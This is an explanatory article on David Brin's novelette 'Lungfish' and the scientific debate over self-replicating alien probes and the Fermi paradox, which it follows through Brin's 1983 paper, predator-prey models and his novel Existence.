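# David Brin's "Lungfish": alien probes, their motives and the Fermi paradox

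## The argument over alien probes before the story, 1975 to 1985

"Lungfish" is a 1986 novelette by David Brin, an American astrophysicist and science fiction writer, first published in his collection *The River of Time*. In the story, self-replicating machines from different alien makers have competed and fought, and humans arrive long afterwards and find what is left. The story draws on a decade of argument among scientists about why nobody has found any trace of aliens. Brin contributed a long review paper to that argument.

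The puzzle they argued about is the Fermi paradox: there are reasons to expect many alien civilizations, and there is no sign of any. The name goes back to the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked colleagues at Los Alamos in 1950 "Where are they?", as *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) recounts. The reasons to expect company came largely from an equation by the radio astronomer Frank Drake:

N = R × P × n(e) × f(l) × f(i) × f(c) × L

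N is the number of technological civilizations in the Galaxy now. R is the number of suitable stars that form each year, P is the share of them with planets, and n(e) is the number of habitable planets in each system. Of those planets, f(l) is the share that develop life, f(i) the share of those that develop intelligence, and f(c) the share of those that develop technology. L is how long a civilization lasts. Brin's *Xenology*, a popular article for the magazine *Analog*, gives the values that Carl Sagan and others favored in the early 1970s. They set each term up to and including f(l) at about 1, and f(i) and f(c) at a tenth each, so N = 0.01 L. Guesses at L led to an estimate of roughly a million civilizations, with neighbors a few hundred light-years apart, which implies that a civilization lasts 100 million years on average.

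Until the early 1970s, most astronomers assumed that interstellar travel was impossible, in which case the silence of a million nearby civilizations would not be very puzzling. Then several engineers and physicists showed that a ship could reach perhaps a tenth of the speed of light without breaking any known physical law.

In *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, the astronomer Michael Hart (1975) started from the observation, which he called Fact A, that no beings from elsewhere live on Earth now. He argued that if other intelligent species existed in the Galaxy, they would eventually have achieved space travel and colonized it, as humans colonized the Earth. Since they are not here, he concluded that they do not exist. He also tried to rule out four groups of other explanations, which *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox* (2016) lists: star travel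 is infeasible, aliens have chosen not to come, they have not had time, or they came once but are not here now.

In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler replaced the colonists in Hart's argument with self-replicating probes, uncrewed spacecraft that build copies of themselves from material they find and send them on to other stars, where the copies do the same. Ornstein (1982) pointed out in *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, a letter about Tipler's argument, that machines avoid both the expense of keeping travelers alive and the travelers' fragility. The sending species pays for one probe. *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007), Tipler's later restatement, treats the probes' spread across the Galaxy after launch as automatic and complete within a few million years. Nobody has seen such a probe in the Solar System, and Tipler concluded from this that nobody is out there to have sent one.

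Tipler did not originate the idea of the probes, though he often gets credit for it. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, trace it in the scientific literature to Michael Arbib in 1974. They also found no evidence that John von Neumann, the mathematician after whom the probes are often named, ever proposed sending his self-copying machines to the stars. Arbib had already asked "What if they start to mutate?", the question central to Brin's later story.

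### How long the spreading takes

The Galaxy is about 100,000 light-years wide, so a craft moving at a tenth of light speed would cross it in about a million years. The Galaxy holds roughly 100 billion stars. If probes copy themselves, a single probe becomes 2^37 probes after 37 doublings, or about 137 billion, which is more than one for every star. If each doubling takes 1,000 years, the copying takes only 37,000 years in total. Most of the time needed to reach every star is therefore spent travelling, and a million years is less than a four-thousandth of the Earth's age.

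In *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe*, Robert Freitas (1980) worked out the first quantitative design for such a machine. He enlarged Daedalus, a British plan for an uncrewed flyby of a nearby star, so that it could brake at its destination and reproduce there. The fueled ship would have a mass of about 10 million tons, nearly all of it fusion fuel, and would reach Barnard's Star, six light-years away, in about 51 years. There it would lower a 443-ton "seed" onto a small moon of a giant planet.

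The seed spends its first 500 years making more miners, refineries and assembly robots, because building a starship with only the machines it brought would take some 390,000 years. By then it has grown into a factory of about 346,000 tons, which produces one complete new probe every 500 years. Fuel comes from the atmosphere of the giant planet. Six separate memory stores, three of them buried on the far side of the moon, hold the full description of the ship. The computers compare at least three of these stores before they copy the plans into a new probe. Freitas assumed technology about ten times better than that of 1980 and offered the design to show that such a probe was plausible, not as a blueprint.

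Freitas's numbers also lengthen the simple crossing time. If probes travel six light-years at a time and stay 1,000 years at each stop, the frontier makes about 17,000 stops and takes some 17 million years to cross the Galaxy. Freitas's own round figure for exploring the Galaxy is 10 million years. Longer flights by the early generations would shorten the time, and Valdes and Freitas (1980), in *Comparison of Reproducing and Nonreproducing Starprobe Strategies for Galactic Exploration*, modeled a scheme in which parents send some of their daughters to distant shells of stars. Even the 60 million years that Eric Jones of Los Alamos calculated for ordinary colonists is only slightly more than one percent of the Earth's history.

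Freitas also took up Arbib's question. Copies are never perfect, so natural selection could in principle act on probes. He estimated that at the mutation rates of living things, significant change would take about a million generations, or a billion years, a hundred times longer than the first sweep of the Galaxy. The first waves should therefore stay much as their makers designed them. If probes met and exchanged plans, a machine equivalent of sex, the time would fall to between one and ten million years, and Freitas thought there was a remote chance of a machine ecology with predators and prey. The Galaxy is more than ten billion years old, so probes launched early in its history would have had ample time to evolve even at the slower rate.

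### Replies to Tipler

Sagan and the physicist William Newman had already answered the argument that alien colonists should have reached Earth by now. In 1981 they suggested that advanced societies would hold their populations steady and so expand slowly, and that people who had conquered aging would become too cautious to go far. Neither reason applies to machines, which have no population pressure to relieve and no long lives to protect.

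Sagan and Newman's 1983 reply to Tipler argued that the probes would not stop doubling by themselves once they had reached every star. With Freitas's ship, the fleet after 37 doublings would have about the mass of Ceres, the largest asteroid. About 67 further doublings would take it past the mass of 100 billion Suns. This has not happened in our Galaxy. According to *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (2019), Sagan and Newman held that nobody would build such machines because they would be inherently dangerous and uncontrollable. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) notes their other suggestion, that some civilizations might have built probes that prey on other probes.

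The appeal to prudence has two weaknesses. First, a builder could program a limit, such as a rule against copying wherever another probe is already at work, which would remove most of the danger that is supposed to deter everyone. One faulty machine that ignored the rule would bring the danger back, unless the working machines hunted it down. Second, prudence has to be nearly universal. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* makes the general point that a mechanism which removes 99% of civilizations does little to explain the silence. If 99% of a million species refrain from building probes, 10,000 species are left who might build them, and a single builder is enough for Tipler's argument.

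Freitas (1984) challenges the other premise, that the probes are missing. His article *Fermi's Paradox*, in *Isaac Asimov's Science Fiction Magazine*, begins with a mock proof that lemmings do not exist: they breed and travel so fast that they should be everywhere, but he has never seen one. He says the proof fails because "should" expresses a judgment, which cannot support a deduction. He then estimates that more than 99.9999% of the space inside Pluto's orbit remained unexplored for objects 1 to 10 meters across, the size a probe might be. A working probe factory up to a kilometer wide in the asteroid belt would also have escaped notice.

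This is a good reply to anyone who treats the absence of probes as an established fact, but it is weaker against Sagan and Newman's runaway machines, which nobody could overlook. Freitas conceded that the evidence rules out civilizations that visibly consume the Galaxy, and he supposed that some unspecified mechanism removes them. Brin had described one possible mechanism the year before.

### Brin's "The Great Silence"

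Brin (1983), in *The Great Silence*, accepts the Hart-Tipler premise that if travel well below the speed of light is possible, spacefaring species "or their machine surrogates" should pervade the Galaxy. The Great Silence is his name for the absence of any evidence that they do. The paper catalogs explanations without defending a favorite. Brin told the magazine Lightspeed years later that it compiled about 70 of them, and that cataloging seemed more useful than jumping to conclusions in a field without any subject matter.

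An enlarged Drake equation organizes the catalog. Drake's version counts the places where civilizations arise, while Brin wanted the chance that humans would meet one. According to a lecturer's online summary of the paper, *The 'Great Silence'*, he added factors for the speed at which a species expands, how long its settlements survive, and how far it approaches or avoids others. Each explanation of the silence must then make at least one factor small. If life seldom begins, f(l) is small; if aliens keep away from us on purpose, the approach-or-avoidance factor is small. Vague explanations are harder to hide this way because anyone proposing one has to say which factor it changes.

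In *Xenology* Brin sorts the explanations for general readers into seven groups:

- Solitude: life or intelligence is rare, or civilizations die young.
- "Magical" technology: species soon discover something that makes radio and colonization pointless.
- Quarantine: aliens avoid us deliberately, as keepers of a zoo or while they wait for us to mature.
- Macrolife: spacefarers abandon planets, and either break them up for material or leave them in peace.
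- "Seniors only": old species turn to other interests or lose their taste for risk.
- "Low rent": the Earth is hard to reach or not worth having.
- Migration holocaust: colonists ruin the worlds they settle, and intelligence takes ages to return.

Most of these explanations fail a test that Brin applied throughout the 1983 paper. He assumed that diversity will prevail unless something enforces conformity, so an explanation is weak if a single civilization could break it by behaving differently. The lecture summary calls this the non-exclusiveness assumption, Brin calls it "non-exclusivity" in the paper's conclusion, and Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes* later calls it the "Principle of non-Exclusiveness". Quarantine, for example, is hard to sustain because stars circle the Galaxy at different rates, so the Sun's neighbors change. A protective species might surround us today, but ten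 million years from now the Sun could enter the territory of a less scrupulous one. The quarantine would hold only if cultures across the whole Galaxy agreed on it. Sagan and Newman's universal prudence has the same weakness.

Brin concluded that only two hypotheses, "Deadly Probes" and "Ecological Holocaust", were "wholly consistent with observation and with non-exclusivity", and he called them depressing to consider. Science Frontiers' *The 'great silence'* (1984) reprints his conclusion.

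Deadly probes are self-replicating machines that destroy other civilizations. They pass the test because they require only one deviant species, which would be enough to spoil other explanations. That species' machines impose the same fate on everybody else, however varied the victims were. The lecture summary gives the example of one paranoid or xenophobic species in 10,000, which would make a hundred among a million civilizations. Life can still be common and star travel easy, because the probes strike soon after a species discovers radio. According to the summary, Brin also considered the risk that probes change as they replicate, which might make a careful species reluctant to send any.

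Passing the test does not show that the hypothesis is true. Brin argued by elimination and had no direct evidence of any probe. The killing, like prudence, would also have to be extremely thorough, because machines that missed one civilization in a hundred would leave thousands alive to spread and be seen. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* also objects that people entertain such hypotheses because they would explain the silence, not because anything else makes them likely.

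The "Ecological Holocaust" is the migration holocaust of the *Analog* list, and Brin gives it the most space there. A wave of settlers moves outward and uses up each world behind it, much as the people of Easter Island used up their forest. Brin wonders whether the extinction of the dinosaurs was the local end of one such wave, though he places that idea near the bottom of his catalog. According to the lecture summary, he breaks his own rule when he suggests that the Earth may be the first ruined world to recover. He returned to the subject in "Just How Dangerous is the Galaxy?" (*Analog*, July 1985), which *The Pump of Evolution* calls a very comprehensive survey of explanations for the Great Silence.

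### Two writers Brin drew on

Brin credits the idea of deadly probes to fiction as well as physics. In Fred Saberhagen's series, which includes the collection *Berserker* (1967), humanity fights the berserkers, automated warships that set out to destroy all life. They replicate as a whole system of ships and robot shipyards, not as single ships. In *Xenology*, Brin uses them to illustrate the case where a civilization releases such a system by accident.

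For the deliberate case he cites Gregory Benford, a physicist and novelist. In Benford's scenario, a paranoid species fills the Galaxy with probes that home in on any new radio traffic with bombs before a competitor can spread. Benford's story "Dark Sanctuary" (1979) had already placed an alien presence in the asteroid belt. The setting was scientifically respectable. Freitas observed in 1984 that astronomers on Earth could not have told an artificial habitat 10 kilometers long from an ordinary asteroid, and *Xenology* proposes the asteroids as the place to look for what earlier visitors left behind, "perhaps whole cities".

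## The 1986 story and its machine characters

Dark Harvest, a press in Arlington Heights, Illinois, published Brin's collection *The River of Time* in hardcover in June 1986. Locus lists "Lungfish" as a novelette and one of four stories first published in the collection. A Bantam paperback followed in 1987. Every printing of the story up to 1997 listed in Author Wars' *Lungfish* is an edition of this collection. The collection came out again in 2014, according to Brin's page for *The River of Time*.

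The story is set in a galaxy that self-replicating probes have settled. It is told from the point of view of one probe, which hides in the asteroid belt and watches humans slowly work out how much danger surrounds them, as Cray (2015) describes in *A River of Time*, a reader's account of the collection on a science fiction forum. The story also includes Saberhagen's berserkers, artificial intelligences, cyborgs and minds uploaded to computers.

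The narrator of "Lungfish" is a lurker, a probe that stays hidden in the Solar System, in the region that both Freitas and Brin had singled out. This choice of narrator reverses Hart's and Tipler's argument, because the reader knows that a visitor is here and that humans haven't found it.

The humans' survival departs from the "Deadly Probes" hypothesis of Brin's 1983 paper, in which the victims never get far enough to investigate. In "Lungfish" people have lasted long enough to begin understanding their situation, though they are still in danger.

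They have also changed who they count as a person. A LibraryThing reviewer of *The River of Time* quotes the story's definition of "mankind", which includes citizens of all types "so long as they could appreciate music, a sunset, compassion, and a good joke." Belonging depends on a heritage and a common set of values, whatever a citizen's bodily shape. The reviewer considers "Lungfish" the collection's most direct treatment of personhood, and its only story with a woman who is a full-fledged person.

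The definition seems to contain two different tests. The first is whether a mind can do things like enjoy a joke or feel compassion, which a machine from anywhere might manage. The second is whether it has a human heritage, which depends on where it comes from. A machine that humans had built and raised could have a claim to that heritage, but an alien probe with the same abilities would have been shaped by another history. The probe could come to share human values, but it is less clear that it could acquire the heritage. The story's definition still goes further than the "machine surrogates" of Brin's 1983 paper, since it allows a machine to be a member of the species and not just its instrument.

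### "The Crystal Spheres" and the rest of the collection

Another LibraryThing reviewer reports that Brin's afterword pairs "Lungfish" with "The Crystal Spheres", which *Analog* published in January 1984. Both stories explain why humans have no neighbors. Humanity has arrived too early to find any in "The Crystal Spheres" and too late in "Lungfish".

The narrator of the earlier story, a space explorer named Joshua, happens to wake from frozen sleep in the same year that a distant probe reports what the characters call a "goodstar" with a shattered crystal sphere. Such spheres enclose habitable star systems, which is the story's answer to the Fermi paradox. The opening, which Lightspeed reprinted, suggests how long people have waited for such news, since Joshua's visitor wears the uniform of a service that shut down thousands of years before.

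One of the two stories explains the Fermi paradox with a physical barrier around every habitable system. Such a barrier would easily satisfy Brin's rule of non-exclusiveness, because it would not depend on what any species chose to do. But it requires inventing a feature of the universe, and Brin himself calls the explanation "fantastic". "Lungfish" is instead based on the kind of probe that Freitas had already tried to design.

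Cray summarizes two other stories in the book about humans and aliens. In "Senses Three and Six", a race that dominates the galaxy has destroyed secret human colonies, and an astronaut who came home from them works as a bouncer in a bar to avoid the race's agents. In "Just a Hint" (1981), humans and aliens observe each other from afar. The aliens cannot understand why humans failed to outlaw war after inventing nuclear weapons, yet they have overlooked the obvious dangers of their own pollution. Like Brin's 1983 catalog, the collection contains several incompatible explanations of the silence.

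"The Crystal Spheres" drew more attention than "Lungfish" and won the 1985 Hugo Award, a leading science fiction prize, for best short story. The few reader opinions of "Lungfish" are favorable. One LibraryThing reviewer lists it among four favorites in the book, and the reviewer who praised its treatment of personhood gave the collection only 2.4 stars. Several others pick "Thor Meets Captain America" or "Tank Farm Dynamo" instead. Brin later worked "Lungfish" into his novel *Existence*, which one member of the forum where Cray posted did not find entirely satisfying.

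## Would a war among probes explain the silence?

The explanation of the silence in "Lungfish" can be set out as an argument:

1. Many civilizations launch self-replicating probes.
2. The probes need the same raw materials, and some of their missions conflict.
3. Copying errors add new kinds of machine, including some that attack other probes.
4. The fighting destroys most of the probes.
5. The survivors hide.

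A species that arises late would then look out at a Galaxy that seems empty.

Brin's story has the rival makers, the fighting and at least one survivor in hiding. But it shows the outcome in only one planetary system, and the silence covers the whole Galaxy. For a war to explain that silence, the fighting must have gone much the same way around nearly every other star. Nobody can have won, because a victor with no enemies left would have no reason to hide or to stop copying itself. Something must also have silenced the makers, which berserkers could have done. Copying errors matter least, because machines that different species built for different purposes can fight without any mutations.

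### One noisy survivor, and one spared planet

The fighting easily satisfies Brin's rule of non-exclusiveness, since it depends on the probes' makers being different. The hiding does not, because a single kind of probe that broadcast its presence, or took asteroids apart on a large scale, would end the silence. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* cites the term "monocultural fallacy" for explanations that need everyone to behave alike.

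The best defense of the war explanation is that selection produces hiding, because noisy probes get destroyed and quiet ones are left. But the hunters must then catch every noisy machine while staying inconspicuous themselves. A reader commenting on Benford's (2019) article *Further Thoughts on ‘Lurkers’* expected the earliest working probes to spread most widely and to be far from quiet, so later machines would have to chase them all down and clean up afterwards. To the commenter, that began to sound like "a hopelessly ad hoc conspiracy theory."

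The Earth's survival is also hard to reconcile with berserkers. Life has existed here for more than three billion years, so berserkers that attack any living world have had ample time to come. Those that respond only to radio have had about a century. If one were waiting ten light-years away, the signal would take 10 years to reach it and the machine, at a tenth of light speed, would take another 100 years to get here, so it might only now be arriving. But in a Galaxy full of probes there should already be a berserker in the Solar System, so the story works only if something has destroyed or disabled the local ones.

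A defender could fairly say that this luck needs no explanation, because only spared worlds have anyone to wonder about it. But the berserkers must still have won almost everywhere else, or we would see other survivors.

### Building the probes and keeping the copies true

Sagan and Newman thought nobody would build such dangerous machines, in which case there would be no war. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, replied that engineers can make copying extremely reliable. For example, a builder can give the plans a checksum, which is a number that no longer matches if the data have changed. A copy that fails the check never starts up.

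Wiley also compares the copying of probes with cell division in the human body. Filling the Galaxy would take roughly 100 billion copies, about one per star. A body goes through some 10,000 trillion cell divisions in a lifetime, 100,000 times as many, and many people never get cancer. Even if probes were no better than cells at preventing runaway copying, the risk of it in a whole fleet would be only about 1/100,000 of one person's lifetime risk of cancer.

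That is the risk for one fleet, and Wiley's own estimates imply a great many. He supposes that between 100,000 and 10 billion societies have existed, counting colonies separately, that at least a tenth of them send probes, and that each of these does so one to ten times. That makes between 10,000 and 100 billion fleets. At a risk of one in 100,000 each, the expected number of runaway fleets is between 0.1 and a million. Better engineering would reduce this number, perhaps by many orders of magnitude, but only for builders who took the precautions. Wiley also sets aside the case of a malevolent species that releases such a machine deliberately, because he says neither side of the debate had it in mind, although Brin had included that case in 1983.

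Wiley suspects that people who fear runaway probes underrate machine minds. He proposes that we should not expect probes to behave in ways we cannot imagine from a group of brilliant, wise human explorers. This is a reasonable argument against a mindless plague of probes that eats the Galaxy. It is a much weaker argument against war among probes, since clever human explorers from rival powers have often fought over territory.

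*A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) makes a milder argument from prudence. Visiting thousands of similar dim stars would probably teach a civilization little, and an ordinary fear of releasing vast numbers of intelligent machines could outweigh the small benefit. To explain the silence, every civilization able to build such probes would still have to reach the same conclusion.

How hard the probes are to build matters too. Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, argued in 2022 that self-replicating probes are imminent. In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025), Ellery expects humans to have self-replication technology within about a century of developing radio, possibly before they can fly to the stars. If so, most species that survive a few centuries of technology could launch a fleet, and they might have a motive to arm it. Ellery points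 out that civilizations that don't know one another's intentions face a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does.

Centauri Dreams' *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (2026) takes the opposite view. The metallurgist asks whether anyone has worked out, step by step, how to turn asteroid rock into finished iron machine parts without supplies from Earth. Electrical insulation and chip packaging look even harder, and the materials would also have to survive 10,000 years or more in transit. If these obstacles are as serious as the metallurgist suspects, there were never any probe fleets to fight a war. This would explain the silence more simply, and it would pass Brin's rule because chemistry and wear constrain everyone.

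If the probes do get built, Ellery would prevent drift with error-correcting codes and a cap on the number of generations, like the Hayflick limit on how often human cells can divide. But a cap also limits how far a fleet can go. At Freitas's six light-years per hop, a fleet capped at 1,000 generations would stop after 6,000 light-years.

Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, proposes that uncorrected errors alone explain the missing probes. Faults build up until the machines no longer work, which he calls an "error catastrophe". Ellery answers that good error correction also prevents this. If Kowald is right about some fleets, they died out without being attacked.

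### Predators and prey

Whether the fighting would destroy most of the probes is partly a mathematical question. Biologists describe hunters and hunted with a pair of equations named after Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra:

change in prey = (b × prey) − (a × prey × predators)

change in predators = (c × prey × predators) − (d × predators)

Prey multiply at a fixed rate b. Predators eat them in proportion to how often the two meet, so the two population sizes are multiplied together. The constant a sets how deadly the meetings are. Each meal helps produce new predators at a rate set by c. Without prey, predators die off at rate d.

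This example counts the probes around one star in thousands and time in millions of years, with b = 0.6, a = 1.333, c = 1 and d = 1. If there are 1,000 prey and 450 predators, then every million years the prey make 600 new copies and lose 600 to predators, while the predators gain 450 and lose 450. Both populations can stay at these levels forever.

If the star starts with 1,800 prey and 1,000 predators instead, the populations cycle. The predators eat most of the prey, then starve, and the prey recover. Prey vary between about 320 and 2,300, and predators between about 90 and 1,260. The two populations reach their lowest points at different times, so there are always at least about 600 machines around the star.

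These rates come from a test case in Forgan (2019), *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*. Duncan Forgan, an astrophysicist at St Andrews, was checking Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand's 2005 suggestion that some probes would mutate into predators and thin out the rest until nobody could see them. He simulated a network of 500 stars in the Galaxy's habitable zone, a ring about 23,000 to 33,000 light-years from the center, with probes traveling between linked stars. Each star had its own pair of equations and room for 20,000 prey. The simulation began with prey and predators at a single star.

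In the basic run, the populations rose and fell about every nine million years and then settled. With these rates, the predators kept the prey to around 1,000 per star, 95% below what each system could support. When Forgan cut travel between stars to almost nothing, the network took 200 to 400 million years to settle, but the totals were nearly the same. When he let the prey breed faster at some stars than at others, the cycles never died away. Large numbers of prey survived in every run, and he concluded that predation is "weak at best, and in effect not a solution at all."

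The number of probes that survive depends on rates that nobody has measured. If the predators were a thousand times deadlier and a thousand times better at turning prey into new predators, the equilibrium would fall to one prey and less than half a predator per star. Real populations that small die out, which the equations don't account for. A star could fall silent this way, but probes from neighboring stars could settle it again, so extinctions would have to happen as fast as resettlement across the whole Galaxy.

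Wiley had already given a geometrical reason to doubt this. The original probes spread outward at top speed. Predators have to stop and copy themselves just as their prey do, so they cannot catch up with the frontier. They can block only the region behind the place where they arise, which Wiley calls a predator shadow. Enough separate outbreaks might confine one civilization's fleet. If many civilizations built probes, though, the areas their fleets reached would overlap and could still cover the Galaxy.

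Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, think that even Forgan's equations overestimate the prey's chances of survival. A predator probe that runs out of prey can probably still mine asteroids, whereas a fox that runs out of rabbits cannot live on grass. When Chen and colleagues added this second source of material, the predators drove the original probes to extinction and then multiplied about as fast as the originals would have done, so the Galaxy still filled with probes.

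They also advise designers against programming a probe to stop feeding when it no longer recognizes its own kind, though this might seem sensible. Linking the two functions makes it more likely that a fault will produce predators that can eat only their ancestors, which is the case where the probes stop spreading exponentially.

Both models deal with a single fleet that turns on itself. In "Lungfish" the fleets come from different makers, a complication that Chen and colleagues mention but do not model. Such probes might treat each other as raw material, learn to evade or defend themselves, or cooperate. I think Chen and colleagues' result still counts against the story's explanation, because a fleet that can both fight and mine does not need its enemies for raw material and can go on multiplying after it has beaten them. For the silence to last, the war has to end in mutual ruin or in a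 stalemate that keeps every side small.

### Looking for survivors and wreckage

A thousand probes per star would be an enormous number across the Galaxy, but they could be hard to find in any one system. In *On the likelihood of non-terrestrial artifacts in the Solar System* (2011), Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu assumed probes about the size Freitas had assumed. They estimated that searches able to detect something that small had covered at most a thousandth of the asteroid belt.

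They also calculated how much a failed search should change the probability that a region is empty. If the odds start out even, searching a fraction f of the region and finding nothing raises that probability to 1 / (2 − f). A complete search raises it to 100%. For the asteroid belt it is 50.03%, so the searches have made almost no difference. For the Moon, which an orbiter was photographing at a resolution of half a meter, they put it at no more than about 65%.

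A war should leave many objects, which improves the odds of finding one. If n relics are scattered at random and a fraction f of the region has been searched, the chance of missing them all is (1 − f)ⁿ. If the worked example's 1,450 machines were in the asteroid belt, a search of one thousandth of the belt would miss them all 23% of the time. With 10,000 wrecks, the chance drops below one in 20,000. So a large field of intact wrecks might already have turned up, but only if astronomers really have searched a thousandth of the belt and could recognize a wreck. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu warn that a 10-meter satellite and a 10-meter boulder look much the same in an orbiter's photograph.

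Wrecks may not stay intact, either. According to *Prior Indigenous Technological Species* (2017), drifting objects without propulsion are subject to collisions, the pressure of sunlight and chaotic changes of orbit, though some might last in the Kuiper Belt beyond Neptune. Old mines would also be hard to identify, since Ellery expects the traces of asteroid processing to look much like the results of natural processes. He would search the Moon instead, where a probe's nuclear reactors could have left unusual ratios of thorium to neodymium or barium.

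*Opportunities for Technosignature Science in the Planetary Science and Astrobiology Decadal Survey* (2022) counts only a handful of searches for alien technology within the Solar System, including searches of some points where gravity lets objects keep a stable position and of part of the lunar surface. Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026), in *The Search for Technosignatures*, report that software can pick out the Apollo 15 landing site in orbital images, but nobody has yet searched the full set of images systematically. They consider the asteroid belt a good hiding place because it has raw materials, weak gravity and few collisions, and they suggest looking there for light polarized by bare metal. *Solar System Surface Technosignatures* (2026) proposes searching rocky bodies from above for signs of landscape engineering, as archaeologists do on Earth.

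None of this would show what happened around other stars, which the argument also depends on. *Micron-Scale Technosignatures* (2026) considers what a cubic meter of lunar soil could reveal about past civilizations in the Galaxy. Grains about a thousandth of a millimeter across can survive the trip between stars and reach the inner Solar System, and the Moon's surface has been collecting them for billions of years. An artificial grain from another star would be evidence of alien technology, but it would be hard to tell a fragment of a destroyed probe from ordinary industrial waste.

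## Brin's return to the idea in Existence and in his essays

Brin returned to the war among the probes in *Existence*, a novel that Tor published in 2012. SF Encyclopedia's *Brin, David* classes it as a fixup, meaning that Brin built it partly from earlier stories, in this case "Lungfish" and two novellas from 2008, "The Smartest Mob" and "Shoresteading".

The novel begins around 2050, when Gerald Livingstone, an astronaut who clears junk from orbit, catches a crystal about a meter long. According to the summary in Kirkus Reviews (2012), the crystal contains dozens of different aliens, who compete for Gerald's attention and are evasive about what they want. Peng Xiang Bin, a scavenger on China's drowned coast, finds a second crystal, whose aliens insist that Gerald's are liars. Thousands more crystals turn up, including some that have lain on Earth for thousands of years and others that are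 only now arriving.

The material from "Lungfish" seems to come near the end, after the plot jumps ahead 25 years. A reader's review on the blog The Well-Rounded Geek describes this part. Dolphins and Neanderthals count as human, much as machines did in the 1986 story. Tor Povlov, a reporter who lost her body in a terrorist attack, is a cyborg. People discover that alien machines fought over the Solar System for eons, and they dig up a killer from those wars in the asteroid belt. An old race of lurkers watches and, for now, keeps quiet.

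The old war, a dangerous survivor and the hidden watchers all return in *Existence*, but the reader meets them in a different order. The reader of "Lungfish" knows about the lurker from the start, while in *Existence* the crystals occupy most of the book before the older machines make them look like latecomers. The humans have also got further than in the 1986 story, and must choose whether to turn themselves into machine "seeds", hide or fight their way out.

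### The crystals

SF Encyclopedia compares the crystal to a chain letter, designed or evolved to spread almost like a virus. The crystals depend on their hosts' industry to make copies, as a chain letter depends on its recipients and a virus on the cell it infects. Their passengers offer everlasting life to anyone willing to give up a biological body. A species that accepts can put copies of its own people into new crystals and launch them toward other stars. Freitas's probe had to build its own factory, whereas a crystal needs only persuasive passengers and a host that already has factories.

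*Our Existence (part 1)*, a post on the blog Logos con carne, explains how the crystals travel. Lasers at the point of origin push a light sail, which folds up for the voyage and reopens near the destination. The crystal then slows down over decades or centuries by swinging repeatedly around the Sun and Jupiter and passing through the upper atmosphere of Venus. Each crystal is cheap to make, so most can fail, as most seeds do.

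A commenter on the blog objected that this braking would not work at high speed, and the numbers support the objection. Brin has spoken of probes that travel at a tenth of light speed, or 30,000 kilometers per second. One swing past a planet can remove at most about twice the planet's orbital speed, and Jupiter orbits at 13 kilometers per second, so a crystal that fast would leave the Solar System without making a second pass. The commenter recalled an estimate that a craft braking by sunlight would take 800 to 900 years to reach Alpha Centauri, which is about half a percent of light speed. At that speed, crystals would take 20 million years to cross the Galaxy. That is still short compared with the Earth's age, though the longer trips would expose them to more radiation damage.

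Brin prefers crystals to radio for economic reasons. He told Lightspeed that a probe costs far more than a radio "ping" but can wait in a planetary system for millions of years, while pings have to be sent repeatedly. At one ping per century, covering a single star for a million years takes 10,000 pings, so a probe that lasts as long is the more economical choice if it costs less than all those pings together.

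Unlike a berserker, which needs no help from its victims, a crystal needs a living, industrious host that it can persuade to copy it, so the host can refuse. Once the host has launched the copies, though, they can spread whether or not it survives. Over many generations, the most common crystals would be those whose passengers talked their hosts into making the most copies, truthfully or not. The quarrel between Gerald's aliens and Bin's is therefore serious as well as comic, because humans have no easy way to tell which group is lying. One way to check is to find out what happened to earlier hosts, and after the time jump people do try to learn whether the aliens' home worlds still exist.

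By Brin's rule of non-exclusiveness, the crystals explain the silence less well than berserkers do, since a single species that turned down the offer could go on to colonize the Galaxy in plain view. The novel doesn't rely on them alone, however. On his page for the book, Brin asks whether every new race stumbles over the same "seven hundred ways to fail". If there were 700 independent hazards and each destroyed only 2% of the species that met it, about one species in 1.4 million would get past them all, so no single hazard would have to be universal. The assumption of independence is the weak point, because a species careful enough to avoid one hazard would probably be better at avoiding the others.

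### Reception

Kirkus Reviews called the novel a "verbose, unwieldy, frustrating, nugget-strewn mess." The reviewer complained that the dullest plot threads go on too long while the most intriguing ones stop in mid-story, and that Brin borrows heavily from his own earlier work and from writers such as Benford and Greg Egan. Some of the borrowing from himself is to be expected in a fixup, a novel built from earlier stories, but the crystals are a substantial addition to "Lungfish".

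Other readers liked it much more. Rob Bedford of SFFWorld, whom Brin quotes on his page, considered it a triumph. The Logos con carne blogger, not quite halfway through, especially enjoyed the short essays between chapters. One essay suggests that civilizations stagnate as their experts know more and more about less and less, until society resembles a termite hive. In the essay's account, the Internet saved humanity, and few past empires would have let it spread freely.

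The ending got less praise. The Well-Rounded Geek called it "kind of a cop-out" because the characters never decisively resolve anything. Public Reading Log's reviewer complained that the most important conflict happens "off camera", during the time jump, but found the book entertaining and liked its twists. The jump may have resulted from fitting a 1986 story about the asteroid belt into a new novel set mostly on Earth.

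### A letter to lurkers

Brin had already written an "Open Letter to Alien Lurkers," addressed to any that might actually exist. It appeared on the website of Invitation to ETI, a project of the Toronto researcher Allen Tough, who thought that a smart alien probe might be reading the Web. Brin dates the letter to 1996, but Invitation to ETI's *Articles for Further Study* lists it under 1999. A version ran in *Science Fiction Age* in January 2000.

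The letter gives eleven possible reasons for the lurkers' silence, and Centauri Dreams' *If the Phone Doesn't Ring, It's Me* (2008) summarizes several of them. The probe may be damaged. Its makers may be waiting for humans to reach some milestone, or hiding from berserkers, or they may find us too weird to work with. They may also be keeping quiet to spare human culture the harm that contact has often done to weaker societies on Earth. Brin answers this last reason by asking whether they are sure we are so fragile. He suggests that they try e-mail or join an online discussion anonymously, where people would take them for eccentrics and play along.

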